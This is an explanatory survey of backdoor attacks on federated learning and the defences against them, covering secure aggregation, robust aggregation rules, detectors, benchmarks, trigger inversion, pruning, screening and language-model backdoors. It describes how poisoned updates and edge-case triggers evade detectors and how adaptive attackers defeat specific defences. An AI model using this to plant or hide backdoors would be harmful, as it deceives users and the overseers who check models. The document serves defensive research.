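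With a limit of 6, the server can tell the two rounds in the example apart. Three clients that send 4 all pass, but a client with an update of 7 cannot produce a valid proof, so the server discards its contribution and marks it as corrupt. The server learns which client broke the rule, but not that its update was 7. However, updates of 3, 4 and 5 also add up to 12, and all are within the limit. If the client that sent 5 is malicious, the server cannot tell.

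The limit on update length has to suit the honest clients, whose updates shrink as the model converges. Lycklama and colleagues ask every client to report the length of its update and set the limit at 1.5 times the median reported length. The median tolerates false reports from up to half the clients. Reporting also reveals roughly how long each update is to the server, which the researchers consider a marginal loss of privacy.

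In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the success of a backdoor attack depended heavily on the trigger and on how often the attacker took part. When the size of updates was limited, attacks confined to a single round failed, even with a rare trigger. An attacker that took part in every round also failed if the trigger was common, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, with a success rate below 10%. On rare inputs, the same attacker eventually succeeded, reaching 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Simple data poisoning also worked on rare inputs, though not always as well, and a data poisoner can easily prove that its update is of normal size.

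Several attackers in the same round can share the work. On the digits, the backdoor with a common trigger almost never succeeded when up to 6.6% of the selected clients were malicious, but its success rate passed 50% when 26.7% were. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding an artificial mark to it. With the limit still in force, this raised the success rate by more than 85% on the digits and by 25% on CIFAR-10.

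Lycklama and colleagues attribute these results to how large models learn from rare examples. A useful model has to learn patterns that appear in only a few clients' data, such as an uncommon way of writing a seven, and it learns a false label for a rare input by the same process. They think a limit strict enough to keep the model from learning false labels would also keep it from learning rare patterns. They still recommend the limit, because an attacker can easily be selected for one round but would need to control more than 1% of the clients to be selected round after round, which means hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. This is a good argument for phones, but it does not apply to a federation of organisations, where a malicious member takes part in most rounds.

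### Comparing the sums of random groups

The server could also learn a little more than the overall sum. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the clients of each round into random groups and lets the server see part of each group's sum. Suppose three groups have sums of 12, 14 and 61. The server sees only the leading digits, 1, 1 and 6, and the last group stands out. In the real system, the server measures how far each group's partly visible model is from the global model. If the distances vary more than they did in recent rounds, the server replaces the most distant group's contribution with the old global model and checks again.

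Clients submit their updates without knowing which group they are in. If they knew, several attackers could spread themselves evenly across the groups so that no group looked unusual. With 27 attackers and 27 groups of 37 clients, the chance that a random division puts exactly one attacker in each group is less than one in a billion.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 simulated clients in 27 groups, using backdoors from Bagdasaryan and colleagues that were triggered by green cars, racing stripes and striped walls. Near convergence, the server detected every attacked round in most scenarios and wrongly flagged no honest group. When attackers outnumbered groups, the server rejected nearly everything and training stalled. About 3% of the clients could therefore stall training even if their backdoor never worked.

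This method reduces privacy somewhat. Zhang and colleagues choose the number of visible digits so that an upper bound on what a group's sum reveals about a client equals the corresponding bound for the global model, which everyone sees anyway. The actual leaks could still differ, so this assurance is weaker than the proof for ordinary secure aggregation.

When a group is flagged, the server learns that at least one of its 37 members is probably malicious, but not which one, and it discards the honest members' work as well. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers must enlarge their updates, even when they attack over several rounds, because backdoors failed below a minimum scale factor in their preliminary experiments. But Wang and colleagues' attackers, who poisoned their data with edge cases, succeeded without enlarging their updates, and a few updates of ordinary size would hardly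 change a group's leading digits.

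## Why an unusual update is not the same as a malicious one

Without secure aggregation, the server can inspect each update before averaging it, and most defences against backdoors do so. They assume that honest updates resemble one another, because honest clients are all improving the same model, and that backdoored updates look different. The second assumption suits model replacement, which enlarges updates, better than data poisoning, in which the attacker runs the normal training program. Honest updates can also look unusual, like the one from the town with green taxis.

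### Krum and the median on six updates

Suppose a model has two weights, so each of six clients sends an update of two numbers. Clients A, B, C and D have ordinary photographs. E is also honest, but its owner lives in the town with green taxis, so its photographs include them. The sixth client is malicious. It sends a large update, (25, −18), in one round and one of ordinary size, (6, 1), in another.

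Krum measures the distance between updates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark by a different group from the one behind SAFELearning, describe it as the first rule with a proof that it withstands malicious participants in distributed training. Krum gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. Here $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for. With six clients and one expected attacker, each update has three neighbours. The closest updates to B's are those of A, C and D, each at a squared distance of 1, so B scores 3.

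| Client | Update | Score in the round with the large attack | Score in the round with the ordinary-size attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 7 | 7 |
| B | (5, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (5, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| D | (6, 2) | 7 | 4 |
| E (honest, rare data) | (1, 6) | 82 | 82 |
| Malicious | (25, −18), then (6, 1) | 2,402 | 8 |

Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, which is B's in both rounds. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. If the server keeps five of the six, it discards the malicious update in the first round, but in the second it discards E's and keeps the malicious one. The scores correctly identify the most unusual update in both rounds, but the server can't tell from distance alone why that update is unusual.

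Another approach is to take the median of each weight separately. In the round with the large attack, plain averaging gives (7.7, −0.5), far from the honest clients' average of (4.2, 3.0). The median gives (5, 2), which is much closer because it ignores extreme values, including E's. If E had sent (1, 60) instead of (1, 6), the median would still be (5, 2). The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest, affects E's update in much the same way.

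Such rules work best when honest clients have similar data. Of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues list, ten, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, assume i.i.d. data.

### Direction, labels, trusted data and history

FLAME groups updates by the angles between them and keeps the main group. It then caps the length of each remaining update at the median and adds noise to the result. In the example, E's update points 59 degrees away from B's, the large malicious update 58 degrees, and the ordinary-size malicious update only 12 degrees. A cut-off loose enough to admit E's update would admit both malicious ones, although the cap would shorten the large one from about 31 to about 6.

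DeepSight examines the output layer, the part of the network that turns its calculations into labels. Changes to this layer's weights can suggest which labels a client trained on. A client that changes the weights for only a few labels is suspicious, because a poisoner may train heavily on its target label. But an honest client whose photographs mostly show kangaroos could produce a similar change. DeepSight also compares how the clients' models score up to 20,000 random inputs. This makes it slow, and Zhang and colleagues found that it took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging.

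FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. If the server's update is $\Delta_0$, client $i$ gets the trust score

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The server rescales every update to the length of its own update, then averages them, weighted by trust score.

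Suppose the server's update is (4, 3). The large malicious update scores 0.30 and is scaled down, so it has little influence. The ordinary-size malicious update scores 0.89 and E scores 0.72, which gives the attacker 16% of the total weight in that round and E 13%. The server's clean data helps against the large update, but it doesn't include green taxis either.

Other defences follow clients over several rounds. FLDetector predicts a client's next update from earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over time and reduces the weight of clients whose totals are too similar. This assumes that fake clients working for one attacker send similar updates. FoolsGold therefore penalises the close agreement that Krum favours, and over many rounds it might well give E more weight than A, B, C and D. Close agreement can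 be a sign of either honest clients or fake ones, depending on the attacker, whose strategy is unknown to the server.

### Which honest clients the tests reject

Wang and colleagues consider this a fairness problem because a rule that rejects edge-case backdoors also tends to reject honest clients with rare data. An attacker might label Southwest planes "truck", while an honest client labels its photographs of them "aeroplane". Both train on images that few other clients have, so both send unusual updates. If the server rejects both, it blocks the backdoor, but the model also loses its best chance to learn what those planes are.

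Main-task accuracy can hide this loss because test sets contain few rare inputs, but it drops noticeably when a rule discards many honest updates. Dao and colleagues trained models on handwriting data divided by writer, with no attacker present. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 68.2% for Krum, 54.1% for the median and 10.2% for FoolsGold.

The damage can grow as clients' data differ more from one another. In one of the two training methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, Krum's accuracy, averaged over several attacks, fell from 72.6% with i.i.d. data to 44.6% with non-i.i.d. data. Plain averaging was less accurate than Krum on i.i.d. data but fell less, from 65.9% to 55.0%.

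An attacker who knows which test the server uses can also submit updates that pass it.

### When nearly all clients are honest

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when malicious clients are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 clients and 10 of them are malicious, the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning. A test catches 95% of the malicious clients and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. On average it flags 9.5 malicious clients and 199.8 honest ones, about 209 in total. The chance that a flagged client is malicious is

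$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990} \approx 4.5\%$$

The test could wrongly flag only about one honest client in 1,000 if half of its flags are to be correct. The same test does much better in a federation of ten hospitals with one malicious member, where about 84% of its flags are correct.

A server may be willing to exclude 200 honest clients to keep out nine or ten malicious ones. The average user would probably not notice the exclusions, but owners of green taxis might. Even so, the server cannot take a flag as evidence of an attack. If it selects 50 of the 10,000 clients at random for each round, about 95% of rounds contain no malicious client, yet the test flags at least one honest client in nearly two-thirds of those rounds.

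A round without flags does not prove safety either. If the test's errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one of the ten malicious clients.

Real detectors can have false alarm rates far above 2%. In rounds without malicious clients, again on handwriting, Dao and colleagues found that FLDetector flagged 5% of honest updates, DeepSight 25.6%, FLAME 39.3% and BackdoorIndicator 99.1%. At DeepSight's rate, only about one in 250 flags in the service with 10,000 clients would be correct, even if the test caught every attacker. Multi-Krum had no false alarms, but only because the experimenters set its expected number of malicious updates to zero for these rounds.

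### What two benchmarks found

Independent comparisons of defences are more informative than the papers that introduce them, where the defences usually look good. Dao and colleagues simulated 100 clients on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round and 10% of all clients malicious. The attack began after the model had converged and continued for 300 rounds. The server could see individual updates but had no clean data. The table gives results for a backdoor with a fixed pixel pattern, except for the last column, which gives the attack success rate of an edge-case backdoor.

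| Defence | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate, pixel pattern | Attack success rate, edge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | – | 58.2% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 41.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 35.4% |

FLAME and DeepSight did worse than no defence. The experimenters measured precision only in rounds where at least one of the ten clients was malicious, so flagging clients at random would have given a precision of at least 10%. Both detectors had a precision below 10%, so they removed honest updates more readily than malicious ones and left the attacker with a larger share of the average.

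Multi-Krum did best, but it used information that a real server would not have. According to the benchmark's text, it also kept the edge-case backdoor below 20%, but the figure in the results table is 35.4%. FLDetector had the same precision and recall against all five attacks in the comparison, which suggests that its decisions depended little on the attack.

The detectors ranked differently on handwriting than on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 results would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector for handwriting. DeepSight caught 93.7% of the malicious updates that carried the pixel pattern, with a precision of 58.1%. Multi-Krum caught 26.3% of them, also with a precision of 26.3%. Against the edge-case backdoor, Multi-Krum caught only 2.1% of the malicious updates.

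Dao and colleagues also compared attackers who send one round of enlarged updates with attackers who send ordinary-size updates whenever the server selects them. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean reduced the success rate of the enlarged updates from 99.4% to 0.8%, but it raised that of the repeated ordinary-size updates from 58.2% under plain averaging to 82.6%. Krum showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 75.8% for the enlarged updates and 5.1% for the repeated ones. They explain that enlarged malicious updates can lie closer to one another than to honest updates, and Krum favors updates that are close to others.

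Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 15 attacks and 17 defences across two datasets, two training methods and both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. On CIFAR-10 they simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The average success rate of seven attacks that aim at particular wrong answers was 57.9% under plain averaging, 17.9% with FLAME, 9.0% with Krum and 8.6% with Multi-Krum. FLTrust held the rate to 18.8% on handwritten digits but only to 46.3% on CIFAR-10.

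FLAME's 17.9% here is hard to reconcile with its 84.2% in the other benchmark. Both groups used the same type of network, poisoned about a third of each malicious batch and set the Dirichlet parameter to 0.5 for non-i.i.d. data. But Zhang and colleagues averaged over several attacks, including simple label flipping, which had a success rate of only 9.1% across all the defences. They also included every client in every round, which gives a detector a larger and more stable group to compare. In the experiment by Dao and colleagues, each round had ten clients drawn at random from 100, and the attack started from a converged model. Neither group tested which of these differences matters most.

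Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-i.i.d. data. They score each defence by adding its relative main-task accuracy to the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails, so a perfect defence scores 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on i.i.d. data and about 1.6 on non-i.i.d. data.

### A theory of when defences hold

The trimmed mean stopped enlarged updates and failed against ordinary ones. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, propose a theory that would explain this. They describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

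$$\delta = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{malicious}}\big] \right\rVert$$

The bars stand for averages over clients, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data those clients might have had. In the six-client example, the large malicious update is about 29.6 from the honest average, and the ordinary-size malicious update is about 2.7 from it. Client E's honest update is 4.4 away, so a filter based on this distance can reject it and keep the ordinary-size malicious update.

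According to the theory, every rule that filters or limits updates stops backdoors above some deviation $\delta_1$, because it either removes a large malicious update or shortens it. But any such rule that lets the model learn also lets through some backdoors with small deviations.

Removal has the opposite weakness, because it works only on weakly planted backdoors. The server briefly retrains the global model on clean data after each round of averaging. This erases a backdoor with a deviation below some $\delta_2$, but erasing a stronger one would take so much retraining that the model would suffer. If the server uses both methods, a backdoor survives only if its deviation lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, so none survives when $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

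Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap. They support the rest of the theory with informal arguments about outliers and how networks learn, so it remains a hypothesis. The trimmed mean fits the theory well. Krum fits less well, since in the comparison by Dao and colleagues it stopped the ordinary-size updates but often failed against the enlarged ones. A single distance does not measure how closely several malicious updates resemble one another.

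To test the theory, Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the server's rule, all its settings and every honest update in the round. A real attacker would probably know less, but a defence that survives this one should also survive weaker attackers. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. One malicious client was enough to defeat Krum, a cap on update length, or removal on its own. Defeating FLAME took two malicious clients, and defeating Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance and direction, took four. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven of the defences.

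When eight of the 20 clients were malicious, removal combined with Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics kept the attack success rate to 27%, 14% and 36% respectively. The paper treats any rate below 50% as safe, which is too lenient for a model that has to recognise stop signs. Using one defence of each type is not enough in itself, because three other combinations failed. Removal with a cap on length failed with four malicious clients, and removal with either of two versions of a median rule failed with two.

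Removal also needs clean data. The server had 2,000 correctly labelled images, or 4% of the training set, slightly fewer than the average client had. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that these could come from public sources or from users who volunteer them. They do not report testing an edge-case backdoor, which could be harder to remove. Two thousand ordinary photographs would probably include few or no examples of the rare inputs that trigger it, so retraining might leave the false label in place.

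### Newer detectors and what they require

Newer detectors try to find the small differences that a careful attacker leaves behind. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, magnify the differences before comparing the directions of updates. Their method raises each number in a normalised update to a power $\varphi$ and keeps its sign. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger entry goes from three times the smaller one to nine times. The server chooses the power afresh in each round:

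$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-k D_t}$$

$D_t$ measures how widely the directions of the updates vary, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest power, and $k$ sets how quickly the power falls as the variation grows. When the updates agree closely, FAROS magnifies their differences strongly. It then finds a core group of clients with the most similar updates and keeps a fixed number of clients whose updates are closest to the group's average.

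Hu and colleagues interpret close agreement among clients as a typical sign of a stealthy attack, but honest clients with similar data also agree closely. FAROS ranks clients by closeness to the core group, so client E could still be excluded.

In simulations with 200 clients, 20 of them taking part in each round, FAROS kept the success rates of three existing attacks between 0.5% and 3.8%, according to the main results table. The accompanying text gives higher rates for some of the same tests, up to 5.8%. With plain averaging, an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 63.7% of the time.

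FedMAST, the detector proposed in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, assumes that an attacker who hides one sign of tampering will make another more visible. It therefore scores some features of an update in pairs. For each feature it calculates how far the client is from the round's median, in units of the typical spread, and combines the two distances $z_a$ and $z_b$ as

$$\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$$

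If the limit were 3, a client that scored 2.5 on each of two features would pass a separate test of each but fail a combined test, where its score would be about 3.5. One such pair is the update's distance from the historical average and the size of its change in a late layer of the network. Testing them together should catch an attacker who keeps the whole update small by concentrating the change in one place.

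FedMAST also compares each update with previously accepted ones and tracks whether a client's updates drift in a consistent direction. It normally rejects a client that fails two of three main tests or whose updates drift strongly. If the accepted group looks wrong, the server can make a new selection, use a more cautious form of averaging or keep the old model.

Under FedMAST, six backdoor attacks had an average success rate of 1.51%, and main-task accuracy was 94.84%. Its developers also built an attack to evade it. That attack had a success rate of 1.53% under FedMAST, 32.84% under FLAME, and more than 99% under Multi-Krum and AlignIns, a 2025 detector that compares the directions of updates.

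MASA, also from 2025, probes each client's model by making it unlearn the main task. As Fenaux and colleagues describe it, the server first blends each client's model with the average model, to reduce differences that come only from non-i.i.d. data. It then trains each blended model to increase its error on clean data. The weights that carry a backdoor are mostly inactive on clean inputs, so a backdoored model's error should rise more than that of an honest client's model. The server rejects updates whose error is too far from the median.

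All three detectors need to see individual updates. Their other requirements differ:

| Detector | Also requires | Test against an attacker who adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| FAROS | An honest majority among the clients in each round | None reported; the three attacks existed already |
| FedMAST | Client identifiers that stay the same over time | One attack, built by the developers |
| MASA | Clean data similar to the clients' | Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack but did not run it |

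FedMAST has the best evidence on adaptive attackers, since its developers at least tried to defeat it. Their attacker knew how the detector worked in general, but not its current thresholds, its records of earlier rounds or the honest updates in the current round. Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker the honest updates and all the settings. Nobody has reported how FedMAST performs against an attacker with that much knowledge. The developers' attack also focused on hiding the update's size, direction and concentration in certain layers, but FedMAST checks other properties too.

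The need for stable identifiers is a bigger problem with phones than with hospitals. FedMAST can assess a client's drift only after the client has appeared several times, and one of its other historical scores starts after five appearances. A hospital soon builds up that record, but for a phone that takes part once, the server must rely mainly on comparing its update with the others in the round and with those it accepted earlier. An attacker who can easily create new clients can also avoid building up a record.

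A server that runs FedMAST learns only which updates the detector rejected. That doesn't show whether a malicious update got through, so the server would have to check the global model itself for a backdoor.

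## Why testing the finished model can miss a backdoor

The simplest check on the global model is to measure its main-task accuracy, but the attacker trains for that too. A malicious client usually mixes its mislabelled examples with correctly labelled ordinary ones, so its training lowers the error on both. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) poisoned image classifiers and found that, on CIFAR-10, they were as accurate as clean ones, while the backdoors worked on about 90% of the inputs meant to trigger them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, report that their roughly 800 backdoored language models still perform well on ordinary tasks.

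Accuracy would be a poor test for a backdoor even if the attacker were less careful. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in it. A model that started mislabeling all 30 would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy across the full dataset.

### How large a test set would have to be

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 natural inputs carries the trigger, and the server tests the model on 10,000 inputs drawn at random. The chance that none of them carries the trigger is

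$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, the server would need to test about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that contains it. A trigger this rare can still be useful to the attacker, because a service that labels ten million photographs a day would receive about 100 that contain it.

A triggered input in the test set helps only if the server knows the correct label and notices the error. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 images, and one green car labelled "bird" is hard to tell apart from the other mistakes. At the same accuracy, a test set of 300,000 images would produce about 15,000 mistakes, about three of them on triggered images. Someone who already suspected green cars could find them, but the server has no reason to check green cars in particular.

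If the trigger never occurs in natural data, as with a square of coloured pixels in one corner of an image, a test set randomly sampled from that data will not contain it, however large the set is.

A tester can also use a language model's own output as test input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared repeating the same prompt with feeding each output back in as the next input, using six backdoored models. Feeding outputs back found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for repeating the prompt. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models. Neither method found anything on one of the six backdoored models.

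### Letting the clients test the model

Together, the clients have far more varied data than the server. BaFFLe, the voting scheme by Andreina and colleagues, uses this data to test each new global model. The server sends the new model and a series of previously accepted models to a random group of clients, ten in the experiments. Each client runs all of the models on its own labelled data.

For every class $y$ the client measures two errors. One is the share of its images that belong to $y$ but receive another label, and the other is the share that wrongly receive the label $y$. It then calculates how much each error changed between consecutive models:

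$$v_y = e_y(w^t) - e_y(w^{t+1})$$

With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per round. Suppose a client has 200 photographs, and the old model mislabelled two of its cars while the new one mislabels eight. The error for cars has risen from 1% to 4% of the client's photographs. If that error hardly changed in earlier rounds, the client will probably vote to reject the new model. In practice, the client treats the 20 numbers as one point and measures how isolated it is from the points of earlier rounds. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server keeps the old one.

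The server needs no data of its own for this and receives only votes, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. A phone taking part for the first time must download about 200 MB of old models, although Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a single attacker used model replacement to make the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voting clients had such images. With a history of 20 models and five votes needed for rejection, the clients caught every attack and rejected 2 to 3% of clean models. The server alone, using its own share of the data, also caught every attack but rejected 11 to 19% of clean models. The clients' varied data therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

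In handwriting recognition, BaFFLe missed every attack when it compared the new model with 10 earlier ones, but caught every attack when it used 20. The attack used in these tests made the model mislabel a whole class of characters, which is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor and is easy for clients to notice.

The CIFAR-10 voters had no triggered images, so they must have detected side effects of the attack, since replacing the model in one step also changes its errors on ordinary photographs. Andreina and colleagues argue that an attacker can't fully control these side effects without knowing the other clients' data. They tested an attacker who adjusted its update until the model labelled the attacker's own clean images correctly. Clients and server voting together caught this attack every time. In two of the three ways of dividing the data, the server alone missed a third of the attacks.

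An attacker who poisons edge-case data builds up a backdoor over many rounds, so each round would probably show smaller side effects. Every poisoned model that passed would also join the history that clients use to judge the next model. Andreina and colleagues tested only model replacement, so their detection rates may not hold for gradual attacks.

Malicious clients can also vote. The number of votes needed to reject a model must exceed the number of malicious voters, who could otherwise reject clean models at will. It must also be low enough for the honest voters who notice an attack to reach it. In the tests with the more careful attacker, up to five of the ten voters misjudged the model. If half of the honest voters miss an attack, BaFFLe can tolerate three malicious voters out of ten, since on average 3.5 of the seven honest voters would notice it. With four malicious voters, only three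 of the six honest voters would notice, too few to outnumber the malicious ones.

This margin is comfortable for phones. If 1% of a large population is malicious, a random group of ten will contain four or more malicious clients in about 2 rounds per million. If 10% is malicious, this will happen in about 13 rounds per 1,000.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to construct the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. Neural Cleanse takes a set of ordinary images and, for each class $t$, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model assign nearly all of them to that class:

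$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) = t \ \text{ for nearly all } x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label the model gives to image $x$, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_1$ is the total size of the changes to all the pixels. The search resembles training, but it adjusts the change to the images instead of the weights. A large enough change can usually force any label, for example by covering the whole image with a picture of a bird. A backdoor lets a much smaller change force its target label. If nine classes need changes totaling 80 to 110 and "bird" needs only 12, the model probably has a backdoor with "bird" as its target label.

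The server still has to decide how unusual a class must be. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for classifiers built on language models, gives each class a score for how strongly the best candidate triggers push inputs towards it. It sets aside the highest score $\mu$, fits a distribution $G$ to the others, and calculates

$$p = 1 - G(\mu)^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose an ordinary class would score above $\mu$ only 1% of the time. With ten classes, $p$ is $1 - 0.99^9$, or about 8.6%, and the model passes if the limit is 5%. With that limit, about one clean model in 20 would fail even if the fitted distribution were exactly right.

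Trigger inversion requires little data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), for example, needs the model's weights, a list of classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from a different distribution than the training data. A federated server has the weights and could collect such images from public sources. The server's main difficulty is that trigger inversion searches for only certain kinds of trigger.

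The single fixed change in the formula works for a coloured square but not for a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a faint overlaid pattern or a slight warping. Neural Cleanse can miss such triggers, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). Some successors, including FeatureRE, therefore search for triggers in the network's internal representation of the image instead of its pixels. A backdoor triggered by green paint is even harder to detect, because it may not respond to a green patch on a photograph of a dog.

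Berta and colleagues tested several detectors on semantic backdoors. They imagined a consumer protection authority that pays a company to train a model and wants to know whether the company has added a backdoor. The authority knows the training data and method but not which images trigger the backdoor. One poisoned model had learned to label fruit and vegetables as "horse".

Each column of the table gives results for 14 clean and 14 poisoned CIFAR-10 models. The score is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. With so few models, scores below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the model.

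| Detector | Ordinary training | Moderate adversarial training | Stronger adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Comparison with reference models | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse, looks for small triggers. Berta and colleagues suggest it failed because semantic backdoors have no such triggers. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it scored zero in all three conditions.

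The last row shows the paper's own method, in which the authority trains clean and poisoned reference models and measures how far the suspect model's outputs are from those of the clean ones. This worked much better, but a federated server can't do it because the training data stay with the clients. If the server asked the clients to train the reference models, the malicious clients could poison those too. The method also takes roughly 100 times as much computation as training one model. When some of the poisoned models were designed to avoid detection, the method's best score was 0.72, equivalent to 86% correct decisions, and K-Arm again scored zero.

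These failures don't contradict trigger inversion's good results elsewhere. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, ran competitions in which teams searched finished models for backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach. But Berta and colleagues point out that most of the poisoned models in TrojAI's public competition had patch triggers and none had semantic ones.

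### Removing neurons that ordinary inputs do not use

A neuron is a unit of the network that produces a number, its activation, for each input. Pixel-pattern backdoors often use neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images. In the standard pruning method, the defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons in one layer by average activation, and removes the least active first. The defender stops when accuracy falls too far.

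The clean images have to resemble the data from all the clients, and a federated server has no such images. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) therefore ask each client to rank the neurons using its own data. The server averages the ranks and prunes the neurons in that order, checking accuracy on a small validation set or asking the clients to report it.

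Malicious clients can submit false ranks to protect the neurons their backdoor needs. Suppose ten clients rank 64 neurons, and the nine honest ones rank the backdoor's neuron first for removal. If the malicious client ranks it last, its average rank is 7.3, so the server will still remove it early. With 512 neurons, the average would be 52.1. For this reason, Wu and colleagues offer a second version of the defense in which each client only votes to keep or remove each neuron.

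Pruning alone completely removed a backdoor that made the model read handwritten nines as ones, but it failed when the target label was five, because that backdoor shared neurons with ordinary digit recognition. Wu and colleagues therefore also limited extreme weights. On small pictures of clothing, pruning and limiting weights together reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by 5.5%. Further training after the pruning reduced the loss of accuracy to 1.7%, but the attack success rate was then 6.4%.

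A server that prunes its model can measure the resulting loss of accuracy but not the attack success rate. Accuracy would fall whether or not the model had a backdoor. Pruning may also remove neurons that recognise rare but legitimate inputs, such as green taxis.

### Screening inputs while the model is in use

The server could also leave the model unchanged and try to detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a screen for systems where the server combines encrypted updates it can't read. The screen first runs a small clean dataset through the global model and records how active the normally quiet neurons become for each class. When the model is in use, the screen rejects a prediction if those neurons' activity exceeds the threshold for the predicted class.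 The paper reports that the screen detected 100% of poisoned images in a model with an attack success rate of 99%.

A screen must also let ordinary inputs through. If it catches every trigger but wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary photographs, the service that handles ten million photographs a day would reject about 100,000 ordinary ones daily to stop 100 triggered ones. Owners of green taxis might again have their photographs rejected more often than other people.

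The small clean dataset is a problem for a federated server. The server might use public images, but the thresholds would then reflect those images and not what clients photograph. *SpecGuard* (2026), a screen for language models, shows the difficulty of setting thresholds. It uses a small model to predict the main model's next words, and treats a low rate of correct predictions as a sign of a trigger. It missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries, but short ordinary answers caused most of its false alarms, and a fixed threshold can become unsuitable when people start to ask different kinds of questions.

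Screens based on activations can also miss less obvious triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested two such screens on language models. Both detected a simple trigger well, but were close to random guessing when the trigger depended on biographical information about the user. The paper's own method, which doesn't use activation patterns, detected that trigger almost perfectly.

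If the model runs on people's phones, the phones have to screen the inputs, since the server never sees them. Successful screening protects the user, but it does not help the server determine in advance whether the model is backdoored.

### Language models

Trigger inversion is harder with language models than with image classifiers. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers. The defender also doesn't know the target output. An image classifier may have only ten labels to try, but the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out.

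Some words lead to a certain response even in a model with no backdoor, so a search for backdoor triggers has to exclude them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reports that none of the earlier search methods it reviews had been shown to recover the real trigger, and that most of them required models known to be clean.
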